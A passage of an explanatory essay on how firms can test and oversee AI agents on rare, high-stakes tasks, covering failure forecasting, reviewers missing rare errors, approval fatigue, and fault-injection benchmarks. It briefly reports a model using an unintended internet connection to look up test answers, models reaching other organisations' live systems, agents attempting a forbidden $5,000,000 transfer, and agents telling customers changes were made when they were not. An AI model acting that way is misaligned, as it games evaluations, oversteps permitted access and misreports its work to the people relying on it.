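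Tests have to be much more frequent than real uses, or a fault will often first show up in an emergency. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the rule of thumb that the number of real uses per year times the test interval in years should be far below 1. Yearly testing gives a reasonable 0.1 for a recovery procedure that a firm needs once in ten years, but 1 for a task that comes up every year, which is too high.

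Frequent tests help only with the faults they can detect. HSE gives an invented example of a valve with 0.016 faults a year, which its owner can test fully only every four years, when the plant shuts down. The average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 3.2%. The owner then adds a quick test every three months that moves the valve part of the way and can detect 0.009 of those yearly faults:

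0.009 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.007 × 4 / 2 ≈ 1.5%

Almost all of the remaining 1.5% comes from faults that the quick test can't detect. Testing every hour would lower the figure only to 1.4%. The nightly backups at DataTalks.Club had the same weakness, since Grigorev had never fully tested a restore.

A firm can also be tempted to stop testing after a run of successful tests. With 0.1 dormant faults a year, a firm would pass nine or ten yearly tests on average before one revealed a fault. By then, a manager could easily conclude that the tests were a waste of money.

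The formula assumes that faults arise at a constant rate, that the interval between tests stays the same, that most of the risk comes from dormant faults, and that each test leaves the equipment as good as new (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*). Several of these assumptions are doubtful for agents.

The fault rate is unlikely to be constant, because new faults tend to come with changes, such as a model update. A firm would do better to test after each important change than to test only on a fixed schedule.

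If a firm needs a month to fix a broken procedure, repairs also add about 0.1 × 1/12, or 0.8 percentage points, to the chance that the procedure is unavailable. This is twice the 0.4% from dormant faults under monthly testing, but during a repair the firm knows that the procedure is broken and can assign a person to the task.

The most serious difference is that an agent can fail when nothing has broken. With the same working tools, it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* separates this kind of failure from the kind in the formula. A stuck valve stays stuck until someone repairs it, so the formula measures the share of time the equipment is out of order. The probability that a programming error shows up at each use is a different quantity, which is fixed, and testing more often does not reduce it.

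Let u be the chance that something the agent depends on has broken, and q the chance that the agent fails even though everything works. Then:

Chance of failure = u + (1 − u) q

| Agent's own failure rate, q | Yearly test (u = 5%) | Monthly test (u = 0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 40.2% |

Monthly tests remove most of the risk for the reliable agent but are almost useless for the unreliable one, which the firm would have to improve or replace. To find out which agent it has, the firm needs many varied attempts at the task. At one run a month, it would take about 25 years to show that q is below 1%, even if every run succeeded.

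A firm might keep a second recovery procedure in case the main one is broken. If both develop faults at the rate above, are tested yearly and fail for entirely separate reasons, both will be broken in about 0.3% of emergencies. If a tenth of the faults affect both procedures, this rises to about 0.8%. Two agents that run on the same model or use the same password store could easily share more than a tenth of their faults.

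### Forecasting failures from a small sample

The methods so far require either a long clean record or enough failures to count. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They used the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that produced a good answer in the test may produce a bad one once in a thousand attempts, and that small probability is useful information even if the test contained no bad answers.

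The method first estimates, for each query in the test, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. It then converts p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises, and it spreads out very small probabilities so that a pattern becomes visible. Among the worst queries, the score tends to follow a straight line:

ψ(n) = A + B log n

Here ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability.

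In an invented example, a test has 1,000 queries. One in a hundred has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in a thousand has a failure probability above 0.1%. For simplicity, the line runs through only those two points.

| Queries, n | Failure probability that one query in n exceeds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) | −2.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) | −1.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) | −1.64 |
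| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) | −1.36 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would very probably see no failures, but the worst query among 100,000 is forecast to fail about one time in fifty.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

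With a margin of error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate of 0.1%, which a firm might accept, or 10%, which it probably wouldn't. The method is therefore more useful for warning that a problem is likely to appear at scale than for producing a figure for a budget. The behaviors it forecast were also unwanted answers by language models rather than failed office jobs, so its accuracy could be different for agents.

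Estimating a very small p by repetition is expensive. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have only about a 5% chance of including a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling, the technique that Gutjahr had applied to ordinary software. They altered a copy of the model so that it failed much more often, collected its answers, and gave each failure a weight:

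weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the same answer from the altered model

The average weight, counting good answers as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are failures, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched the results of brute-force repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

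Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each of 309 queries in 25 ways without changing its meaning. Rewording could shift the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. A test that uses only one wording of a task may therefore predict very poorly how the agent will respond when a colleague phrases the request differently.

They then used 30% of the reworded queries to forecast the worst failures among the remaining 70%, and the forecasts came close. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the split was random and nearly every query in the second group closely resembled some in the first.

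An ordinary firm can't yet use this technique on a commercial agent, because it requires access to the model's internal workings. The experiments also covered fairly small open models that gave single answers without reasoning first. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the technique to longer exchanges but have not tested the extension.

Both forecasting methods also depend on the test queries coming from the same mix as those in actual use. Jones and colleagues say that developers can get closer to that mix by collecting queries from a trial with real users, but that this doesn't deal with changes over time. Seasonal work is one such change. A firm could sample 900 of its agent's jobs in June and make a good forecast of the worst refund among the next 90,000. But if the sample contains no year-end close, the forecast doesn't cover one. The firm would need a separate forecast based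 on a varied set of closes.

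## People as reviewers of rare errors

Firms usually have a person check an agent's work when a mistake would be expensive. The value of the check depends on the share of mistakes the person catches. In the earlier example of a firm with 10,000 jobs a year, the agent's four expected failures on rare jobs cost $800,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of them reduces the loss to $80,000, but one who catches 14% reduces it only to $688,000.

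A reviewer can miss an agent's mistakes because the mistakes are rare or because the task is. If an agent gets one refund in a thousand wrong, the reviewer approves hundreds of correct ones between mistakes and may stop looking closely. Mistakes in a year-end close may be common, but the person who checks it sees only one close a year and may not remember what a wrong one looks like. A database migration can combine the two problems, because one destructive command may come after dozens of harmless ones and the reviewer may never have overseen a migration.

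### Searching for rare targets

*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in Nature in 2005, reports the best-known experiment on rarity and detection. Volunteers looked at pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage and said whether each one contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

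*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those two figures don't show how much rarity contributed to these misses, since a tumor or a weapon can be hard to spot even when the reviewer expects one.

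People also seem more likely to miss a kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-search game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity, because players had seldom seen the rarest items. Either way, someone who catches an agent's mistakes every day may still miss a kind of mistake that comes up once a year.

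### Hasty answers

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the "no" key out of habit. They repeated the tool search with twenty young adults and gave half of them a key for reversing their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed, with correction key |
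|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the people with the key had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the other group. The experiment was small. Each group had ten people, who each saw 20 tools in the 2% condition, so each of those percentages is based on 200 tools.

Later work did not support the stronger conclusion that corrections remove the effect. According to Peltier and Becker, two other research groups failed to replicate that finding, and one of the original pair later reported the usual effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes the effect to hasty answers only in some circumstances.

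Letting reviewers take back an approval would still take little work to add, and it would help with slips. But an agent may carry out a deletion the moment someone clicks "approve", so the software would have to wait a few seconds before acting. This delay is different from making people wait before they answer, which Becker and colleagues list among the remedies that failed.

### A higher threshold and a shorter search

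*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) reports that making targets rare changed how much evidence volunteers needed before saying a target was present and how soon they gave up looking, but not their ability to tell targets from other objects.

The change in threshold makes sense for anyone trying to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each item looks. Correct items score 0 on average and wrong ones 3, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects anything above a threshold t. If p is the share of items that are wrong, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

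t = 1.5 + ⅓ × ln[ (1 − p)/p × F/M ]

When half the items are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold t is 1.5, and the reviewer misses about 7% of the wrong items. The next table shows the results of three thresholds for 10,000 items, 100 of which are wrong.

| Threshold | Wrong items missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, as if half the items were wrong | 7 | 661 |
| 3.03, best if both mistakes cost the same | 51 | 12 |
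| 2.26, best if a miss costs ten times as much | 23 | 117 |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3.03 cuts the reviewer's mistakes from 668 to 63, but the reviewer then misses half of the wrong items. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold stays at 1.5. A firm that could lose $200,000 on a bad close should therefore want its reviewer to raise hundreds of false alarms. In practice, colleagues will complain about the false alarms long before anyone discovers the first miss, which pushes the reviewer to raise the threshold.

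The shorter search causes separate misses, because no threshold helps with an item the reviewer never looked at. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare. In Peltier and Becker's study of 141 students, those who searched longer before answering "no" were more accurate on rare targets, with a correlation of 0.79. Giving up early may not always be the cause, though. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects that explanation for moving displays.

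In some experiments, people began to count borderline items as targets once clear ones became scarce. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts this with the tendency to miss rare targets. One proposed explanation for the difference is whether people are told when they are wrong. Feedback can't fully explain it, since Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers got none and still missed the rare tools. A reviewer of agents may become fussier about odd wording in an email while getting worse at noticing a plainly wrong account number.

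### Loss of skill

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch a system that seldom fails and take over when it does. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't use. Takeovers also tend to happen in abnormal conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

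The argument was about factories and aircraft, but it also applies to accounting. An accountant whose agent does the month-end closes loses the practice needed to check the year-end close.

Evidence from medicine suggests that people can lose their skills quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

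The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study was not randomised, and a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Each of the 19 doctors had also done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study can't show whether the fall would be larger or smaller for beginners. The growths were not rare either, as the doctors found them in about a quarter of patients.

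Pilots seem to lose some skills faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even though they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a moving map, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, and the researchers had no record of how well these pilots flew before they got used to automation.

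Checking an agent's work mostly means knowing what state the accounts or the migration should be in and noticing when something is wrong. Casner and colleagues thought that pilots might keep skills of this kind better if they stayed mentally involved while the automation flew. It is hard to keep reviewers that involved when they only click a button.

### Approving agents' actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the most direct figures on how people review agents. Users of this coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission to act. This doesn't prove they were careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only those would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, but a plan is easier to have an opinion on than a single command, and many of the rejections may have been matters of taste.

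Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and missed 116, of which the testers caught 6. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the human check added little more than half a percentage point. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently hard for people too.

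The experiment is an imperfect guide to ordinary work. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify a change to it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. The study had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands often, so it can't show whether testers missed them because they were rare or because the testers were bored, rushed or unable to recognise the danger. The decline over a session fits the visual-search results, but tiredness would also produce it. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real reviewers could do three times better and still miss more than half.

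Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A model rather than a person graded the harm.

Many users have reduced the number of approval requests they see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

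People also review agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reported. By around 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with ten sessions. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic cautions that some of the rise in sessions without approval may reflect users adjusting the product's settings to their preferences.

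Stepping in works only if the user notices something. In the DataTalks.Club migration, Grigorev noticed the duplicate resources but not the unpacked archive that led to the deletion.

Since October 2026, most of Anthropic's apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans have moved towards using the classifier by default. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions. That is sensible, given that the classifier missed a tenth of the dangerous commands. But it is also the arrangement Bainbridge warned about, because someone who no longer reviews everyday commands will be asked to judge the most dangerous ones.

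### From pictures to plans and logs

Checking a migration plan is different from searching for a T among Ls. Fleck and Mitroff made a similar point about radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, whereas their volunteers answered in under three seconds and did so 1,400 times. They doubted that hasty key presses could explain many missed tumors. By the same reasoning, haste should matter far more for permission requests, which a user may dismiss in a second, than for annual accounts that take an afternoon to check.

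The shift in threshold should extend beyond pictures, because the formula above applies to anyone who decides yes or no on uncertain evidence and has a belief about how often the answer is yes. The tendency to stop early probably carries over too, since a reader can abandon a log as easily as a picture.

Other results suggest that a log could be harder to review than a picture. Radiologists now often scroll through hundreds of slices of a scan. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports signs that when they read scans this way, a larger share of the items they miss are ones they overlooked altogether, possibly because they overestimate how much they have covered. A reviewer scrolling through thousands of lines could easily do the same. Wolfe also reports that finding one target makes people less likely to report another. An accountant who corrects a misdated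 invoice may then feel finished and overlook a missing one.

The experimenters also tell participants what to look for, but a reviewer of a rare task often doesn't know. Wolfe and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan, and only 4 of the 24 radiologists searching it for nodules reported the gorilla. A reviewer checking a migration for lost rows could likewise miss an agent's decision to switch off the backups, even though it is in plain view.

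Text has the advantage that a reviewer can use checks that work equally well however rare the errors are, such as comparing an agent's closing balances with the bank's or counting the rows before and after a migration. Measuring how rarity affects this kind of review would require giving reviewers the same agent errors at different frequencies, and no one appears to have done that.

### Inserted errors and refresher sessions

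If people miss errors because they expect none, one remedy is to show them more. Many countries require airport X-ray machines to occasionally insert images of fake weapons into the scans of real passengers' bags. When the screener spots one, the machine reveals that it was fake. The authorities use the system mainly to train screeners and to find those who need more training, but the fakes might also keep screeners alert.

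Becker and colleagues tested that idea on students who searched pictures for a target letter. In one experiment, 25 of 250 pictures contained the target. The researchers then added 50 pictures, all with a target, and told the students afterwards where it had been. Detection improved on the original pictures, which still came without feedback. A single refresher session of 50 pictures midway through the task, half of them with a target, worked about as well. In a later experiment with eye tracking, inserted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%.

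In that later experiment, the students looked sooner at items resembling the inserted targets, but they didn't look at more items. This explains the method's main weakness. When students had to search for both a T and an O, inserting only Ts made them better at finding Ts but not Os. Fake errors in a set of accounts would therefore have to resemble the errors the agent really makes, and a firm that has seen only one failed close may not know what those are.

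The dose was also large. With 50 inserted targets, the share of pictures containing one rose from 10% to 25%. If r of N real requests are wrong, the number of fake errors that brings the share up to q is

k = (qN − r) / (1 − q)

If a reviewer sees one bad request in 1,000, raising the share of bad requests to 10% takes 110 fake ones. Reviewing the fakes would be tolerable if each took a few seconds, but not if each were a set of annual accounts. Fewer fakes could be needed if a lower share is enough, but Becker and colleagues did not test this at such low rates.

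Results conflict on whether the extra detections come with more false alarms. Peltier and Becker report that an earlier experiment with refresher sessions increased both, as if the sessions had only lowered people's threshold for reporting a target. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, although these were so rare in their task that a small increase would have been hard to detect. A lower threshold may still be worthwhile for an expensive rare job. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read every scan. Results for double reading are mixed, and it doubles the labor.

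Agents make fake errors easier to insert in one respect, because software can change the command a reviewer sees without changing the one that runs. Anthropic's experiment did this, so approving the dangerous command did no harm. A firm could do the same with its own staff to learn how many fakes they catch. It would need to tell them about each fake immediately and make sure that rejecting one doesn't delay the real command. Fake entries in live accounts would be riskier, because someone has to remember to remove them.

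Changing the question has also had some success. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the effect of rarity disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was there. The effect came back when another team also asked whether the chosen item was a target. Reviewers could similarly be required to name the riskiest step in every plan. This would at least prevent them from approving plans without reading them, but deciding whether to stop that step would be as hard as before.

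A firm can also filter what its reviewers see. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 89% of those and 1% of the safe ones. It blocks about 19 commands, nearly half of them dangerous, and a reviewer checks only those. Wolfe's volunteers missed 7% of the tools when tools appeared about that often, compared with 30% when tools were rare. The classifier lets through about one dangerous command that the reviewer never sees, so the reviewer can catch at most nine of the ten.

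Some people are better than others at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker cite a study of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own experiment, students who did well when half the pictures contained a target also tended to do well when a tenth did, with a correlation of 0.67. An employer could therefore learn something about candidates from a test of 54 pictures, whereas a test with targets as rare as cancer is in screening would need thousands. The equivalent test for an accountant would be a few old closes with many planted errors, though nobody has checked whether a good score on those predicts who will catch the one error in a real close.

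## Rehearsals, approvals and limits

A firm can decide in advance which rare tasks deserve attention, try them out, and limit the harm from those that still go wrong. Researchers have tested how agents cope with broken tools and whether they ask for help, and Google has published an account of its disaster drills. But many of the other steps are ordinary engineering practice that nobody seems to have tested on agents.

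### Listing the rare tasks

A month of logs probably won't include a year-end close, so the firm also has to look for rare tasks in other records. Its calendar shows tax deadlines and audits, and its contracts show when a supplier's service ends. Recovery plans describe procedures that staff may never have run. Several years of logs will show commands that ran only once or twice, and reports on past incidents include operations that nobody had planned.

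The list should also include drastic methods that an agent might choose on its own, such as deleting a system and rebuilding it. The agent's permissions are the best guide to these. If its account can delete a database, deletion belongs on the list even if nobody would ask for it.

The firm can then rank the tasks by multiplying how often each comes up by the cost of a failure. The figures below are for an invented furniture maker with 12 staff.

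| Rare task | Where it turns up | Times a year | Cost of a failure | Yearly exposure | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring systems from backup | Recovery plan | 0.1 | $300,000 | $30,000 | No, if the restore damages the only backup |
| Closing the year's books | Calendar | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Mostly, until it files the accounts |
| Changing payroll provider | Contract | 0.2 | $40,000 | $8,000 | Partly |
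| Renewing the website's certificate | Old logs | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Yes, within an hour |

The exposure is the average yearly loss if every attempt failed. Multiplying it by the failure rate would give the expected loss, but the firm doesn't know that rate yet. When two tasks have similar exposures, the one that is harder to undo should come first. The certificate probably needs only a calendar reminder, while the backup and the close are worth rehearsing.

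### Replaying old cases

The simplest rehearsal uses a job someone has already done. The firm gives the agent a copy of last year's books as they stood before the close and compares the result with the accounts its accountant signed.

The agent must not be able to find the finished accounts, which takes some care because last year's closing balances are also this year's opening balances. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up the answers to a test. The copy also shouldn't contain working passwords for the bank or other live systems. In July 2026, according to TechTarget, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' live systems.

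The firm can make more test cases from one replay by changing a single fact whose effect on the accounts it can work out beforehand. For example, if it adds a $3,000 repair bill for December, profit before tax should fall by $3,000, which a program can check without an accountant. These altered cases are weaker evidence than a fresh set of books, but they can include situations the firm has not yet faced.

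To rehearse a recovery, staff should restore a full backup to a separate machine, check that the software starts, compare the number of records with the live system, and time the whole operation. Amazon's restart of S3 in 2017 worked but took longer than its engineers expected.

### Disaster drills

Some large software firms deliberately break their own live systems, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures in the company's systems to test whether the systems could withstand them.

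Google has run disaster drills since 2006, and they cover business processes as well as machines (O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*). *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes one that simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View. The organisers shut down a data centre and disconnected the headquarters. Some teams had planned to move their services to their own workstations if they lost the data centre, but the disconnection cut off the workstations too.

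Many of the problems involved documents and people. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan, but the call could hold only 40. A system for tracking approvals moved successfully to another site but was useless because all the critical approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could change the list. At a data centre running on generators, staff couldn't find the procedure for emergency spending, and an employee offered to put a six-figure diesel bill on a personal credit card.

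A firm that tested only its agent would miss problems like these. An agent may correctly ask for approval of a year-end entry and still get stuck because the only approver is on holiday. Google's account includes no comparison of outages before and after the drills began, so it is evidence that drills find faults but not of how many outages they prevent.

### Injecting faults into an agent's tools

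A firm can also break an agent's tools on purpose. Software placed between the agent and a tool delays the tool's response or returns an error or a wrong answer at a chosen moment. Several benchmarks from 2026 work this way. They don't vary how rare the task is, but an agent is more likely to encounter a broken or changed tool in a procedure that nobody has run for a year.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks, first with working tools and then with four kinds of fault. The table shows the models' average recovery rate when the prompt warned them that tools might fail. Recovery could mean trying again, using another tool or sensibly abandoning an impossible task.

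| What the tool returned | Fault that went away on a second try | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81% | 38% |
| A plausible but wrong result | 28% | 18% |

Agents usually trusted a wrong result if it was in the right format. With faulty tools, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 22% to 42%, compared with 77% when the tools worked.

The main difficulty seems to be working out what has gone wrong. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced faults such as renamed fields and conflicting sources into 1,106 tasks, all of which remained solvable. The best of 12 models solved 51.3%. When models failed tasks in a sample of 200, the researchers told them what was wrong with the tools, and accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points. Giving the models ten more rounds without this information added only 3.5 to 11.5 points. A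 note in the written procedure that the bank renamed a column in June may therefore help an agent more than extra time.

A larger model may cope with tool faults no better than a smaller one. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested agents with faults modelled on problems reported in 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects. The faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. An open model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as one with 20 billion. The researchers call this a stress test because people tend to report faults that persist, so a firm with well-maintained tools should see a smaller drop.

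A firm's own tests will be more useful if it can repeat each fault exactly. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) contains 6,800 tasks in which the same fault occurs at the same point every time, so a developer can change one instruction and see whether it helped. Sigdel and Baral have tested only simple scripted programs on it, not language models.

### Limiting the damage

Some failures will get through every rehearsal, so the firm also needs limits that work when the agent is wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three models that tried to make a simulated bank transfer of $5,000,000 when they should have refused. The transfers failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

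Deletion protection makes a system refuse to delete a database until someone switches the protection off. It does little good if the agent's own account can switch it off. At least one backup should also be in an account that the agent can't reach, so that the agent can't delete both the data and the backup.

A preview lists the changes a command would make before the command runs. The preview at DataTalks.Club showed far more changes than Grigorev expected, but the agent was already carrying them out. Software can require a person's approval before running any command whose preview shows a deletion or more than ten changes.

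Staged rollout means applying a change to a small part of the system first. In Azure's leap-day outage, engineers updated seven clusters at once and disconnected them all. If a migration damages 2% of a firm's customer records, a first batch of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one damaged record. If it damages only one record in a thousand, the chance is under 10%. One good batch therefore doesn't prove that the migration is safe, and the firm should increase the batch size gradually and automatically check every record it can.

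The firm can require a second approver for irreversible steps. But a second approval may add little, given how many dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved. The approver should see the consequence in plain terms, such as "permanently deletes 48,000 customer records", along with the date of the last successful test restore. Google's drill also suggests naming a substitute approver in advance, preferably at another site.

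Repairs need a limit too, like the one that stopped Azure's automatic repairs. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer interviewed by TechTarget, warns that an agent may make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it.

All these limits lead agents to send questions to people, and many questions may arrive at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout. Suppose an accountancy practice uses agents to close the books of 300 clients over 20 workdays, and each close raises four questions that take 15 minutes each to answer. Answering them all takes 300 hours, or 15 hours a day, which is about two people's work. If half of the questions come in the last five days, the practice will need nearly four people on those days. It can save much of this time by grouping identical questions, because a confusing new tax rule may raise the same question for all 300 clients.

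### Checking whether an action worked

A tool may report success when nothing has changed. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this fault with a simulated airline booking system that confirmed changes to reservations without making them. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. In 57 of those runs, the agent never saw the real reservation, and in 27 it did so too late. In the other 17, it had already seen the unchanged reservation but relied on the report anyway.

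Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna read the real reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never read the reservation and got all 30 runs wrong. In a matched comparison, agents relied on the false report in 76 of 115 runs when they had a cue to read the reservation back, and in all 115 when they did not. Adding such a cue to a written procedure takes almost no effort. For the most important steps, ordinary software should compare the record with the intended change, because some agents read the real reservation and still relied on the false report.

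An interruption can cause the opposite problem, in which an action takes effect but the agent never receives confirmation. If the connection drops while an agent is paying a supplier, trying again may pay the supplier twice, but assuming the payment went through may leave the supplier unpaid. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded agent requests in a test system and deliberately interrupted them. In 200 cases involving a crash or a repeated request, each of the simpler set-ups duplicated the action 117 times. A set-up with full safeguards never did. It gave each action its own identifier, so that the receiving system could ignore a repeat, and kept a lasting record of what it had started.

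After a crash, the full system queried the receiving system to find out what had happened. When Xu switched off this check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken place.

Automatic checks can also catch some wrong results. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested a simple check for numbers that had no basis in what the agent had looked up. It caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 runs. In a separate part of the study, software restarted suspect runs from the last step where the agent had gathered facts, which raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. Restarting suits draft accounts much better than payments, because rerunning the agent doesn't reverse a payment the firm has already made.

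### Stopping at an unfamiliar task

Ideally, an agent would notice when a task is unfamiliar and ask for help. Research on this mostly tests whether agents notice missing or contradictory information, which is related to unfamiliarity but easier to test for.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change gives it a reason to refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models handled 80.6% of the ordinary tasks correctly, but 59.1% of those where they should have held back. They were no better at holding back when the task involved changing something than when it only required a report.

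Conflicting evidence was the hardest kind of problem, with an average of 28% of pairs correct. An agent closing the books could face this problem when two stock counts disagree. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agent had already seen that reason before 74% of the failures. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A procedure can make this less likely by putting every check before the first irreversible step.

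Agents are also poor at asking for information they need. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 300 programming and database tasks, each with several essential facts missing or unclear, and a way to ask about them. The models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts, but only 4–24% when they had to notice the gaps and ask. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the system, but only 11% when it had just the written request. Asking an agent before it starts whether it understands the job is therefore unlikely to reveal most of the difficulties.

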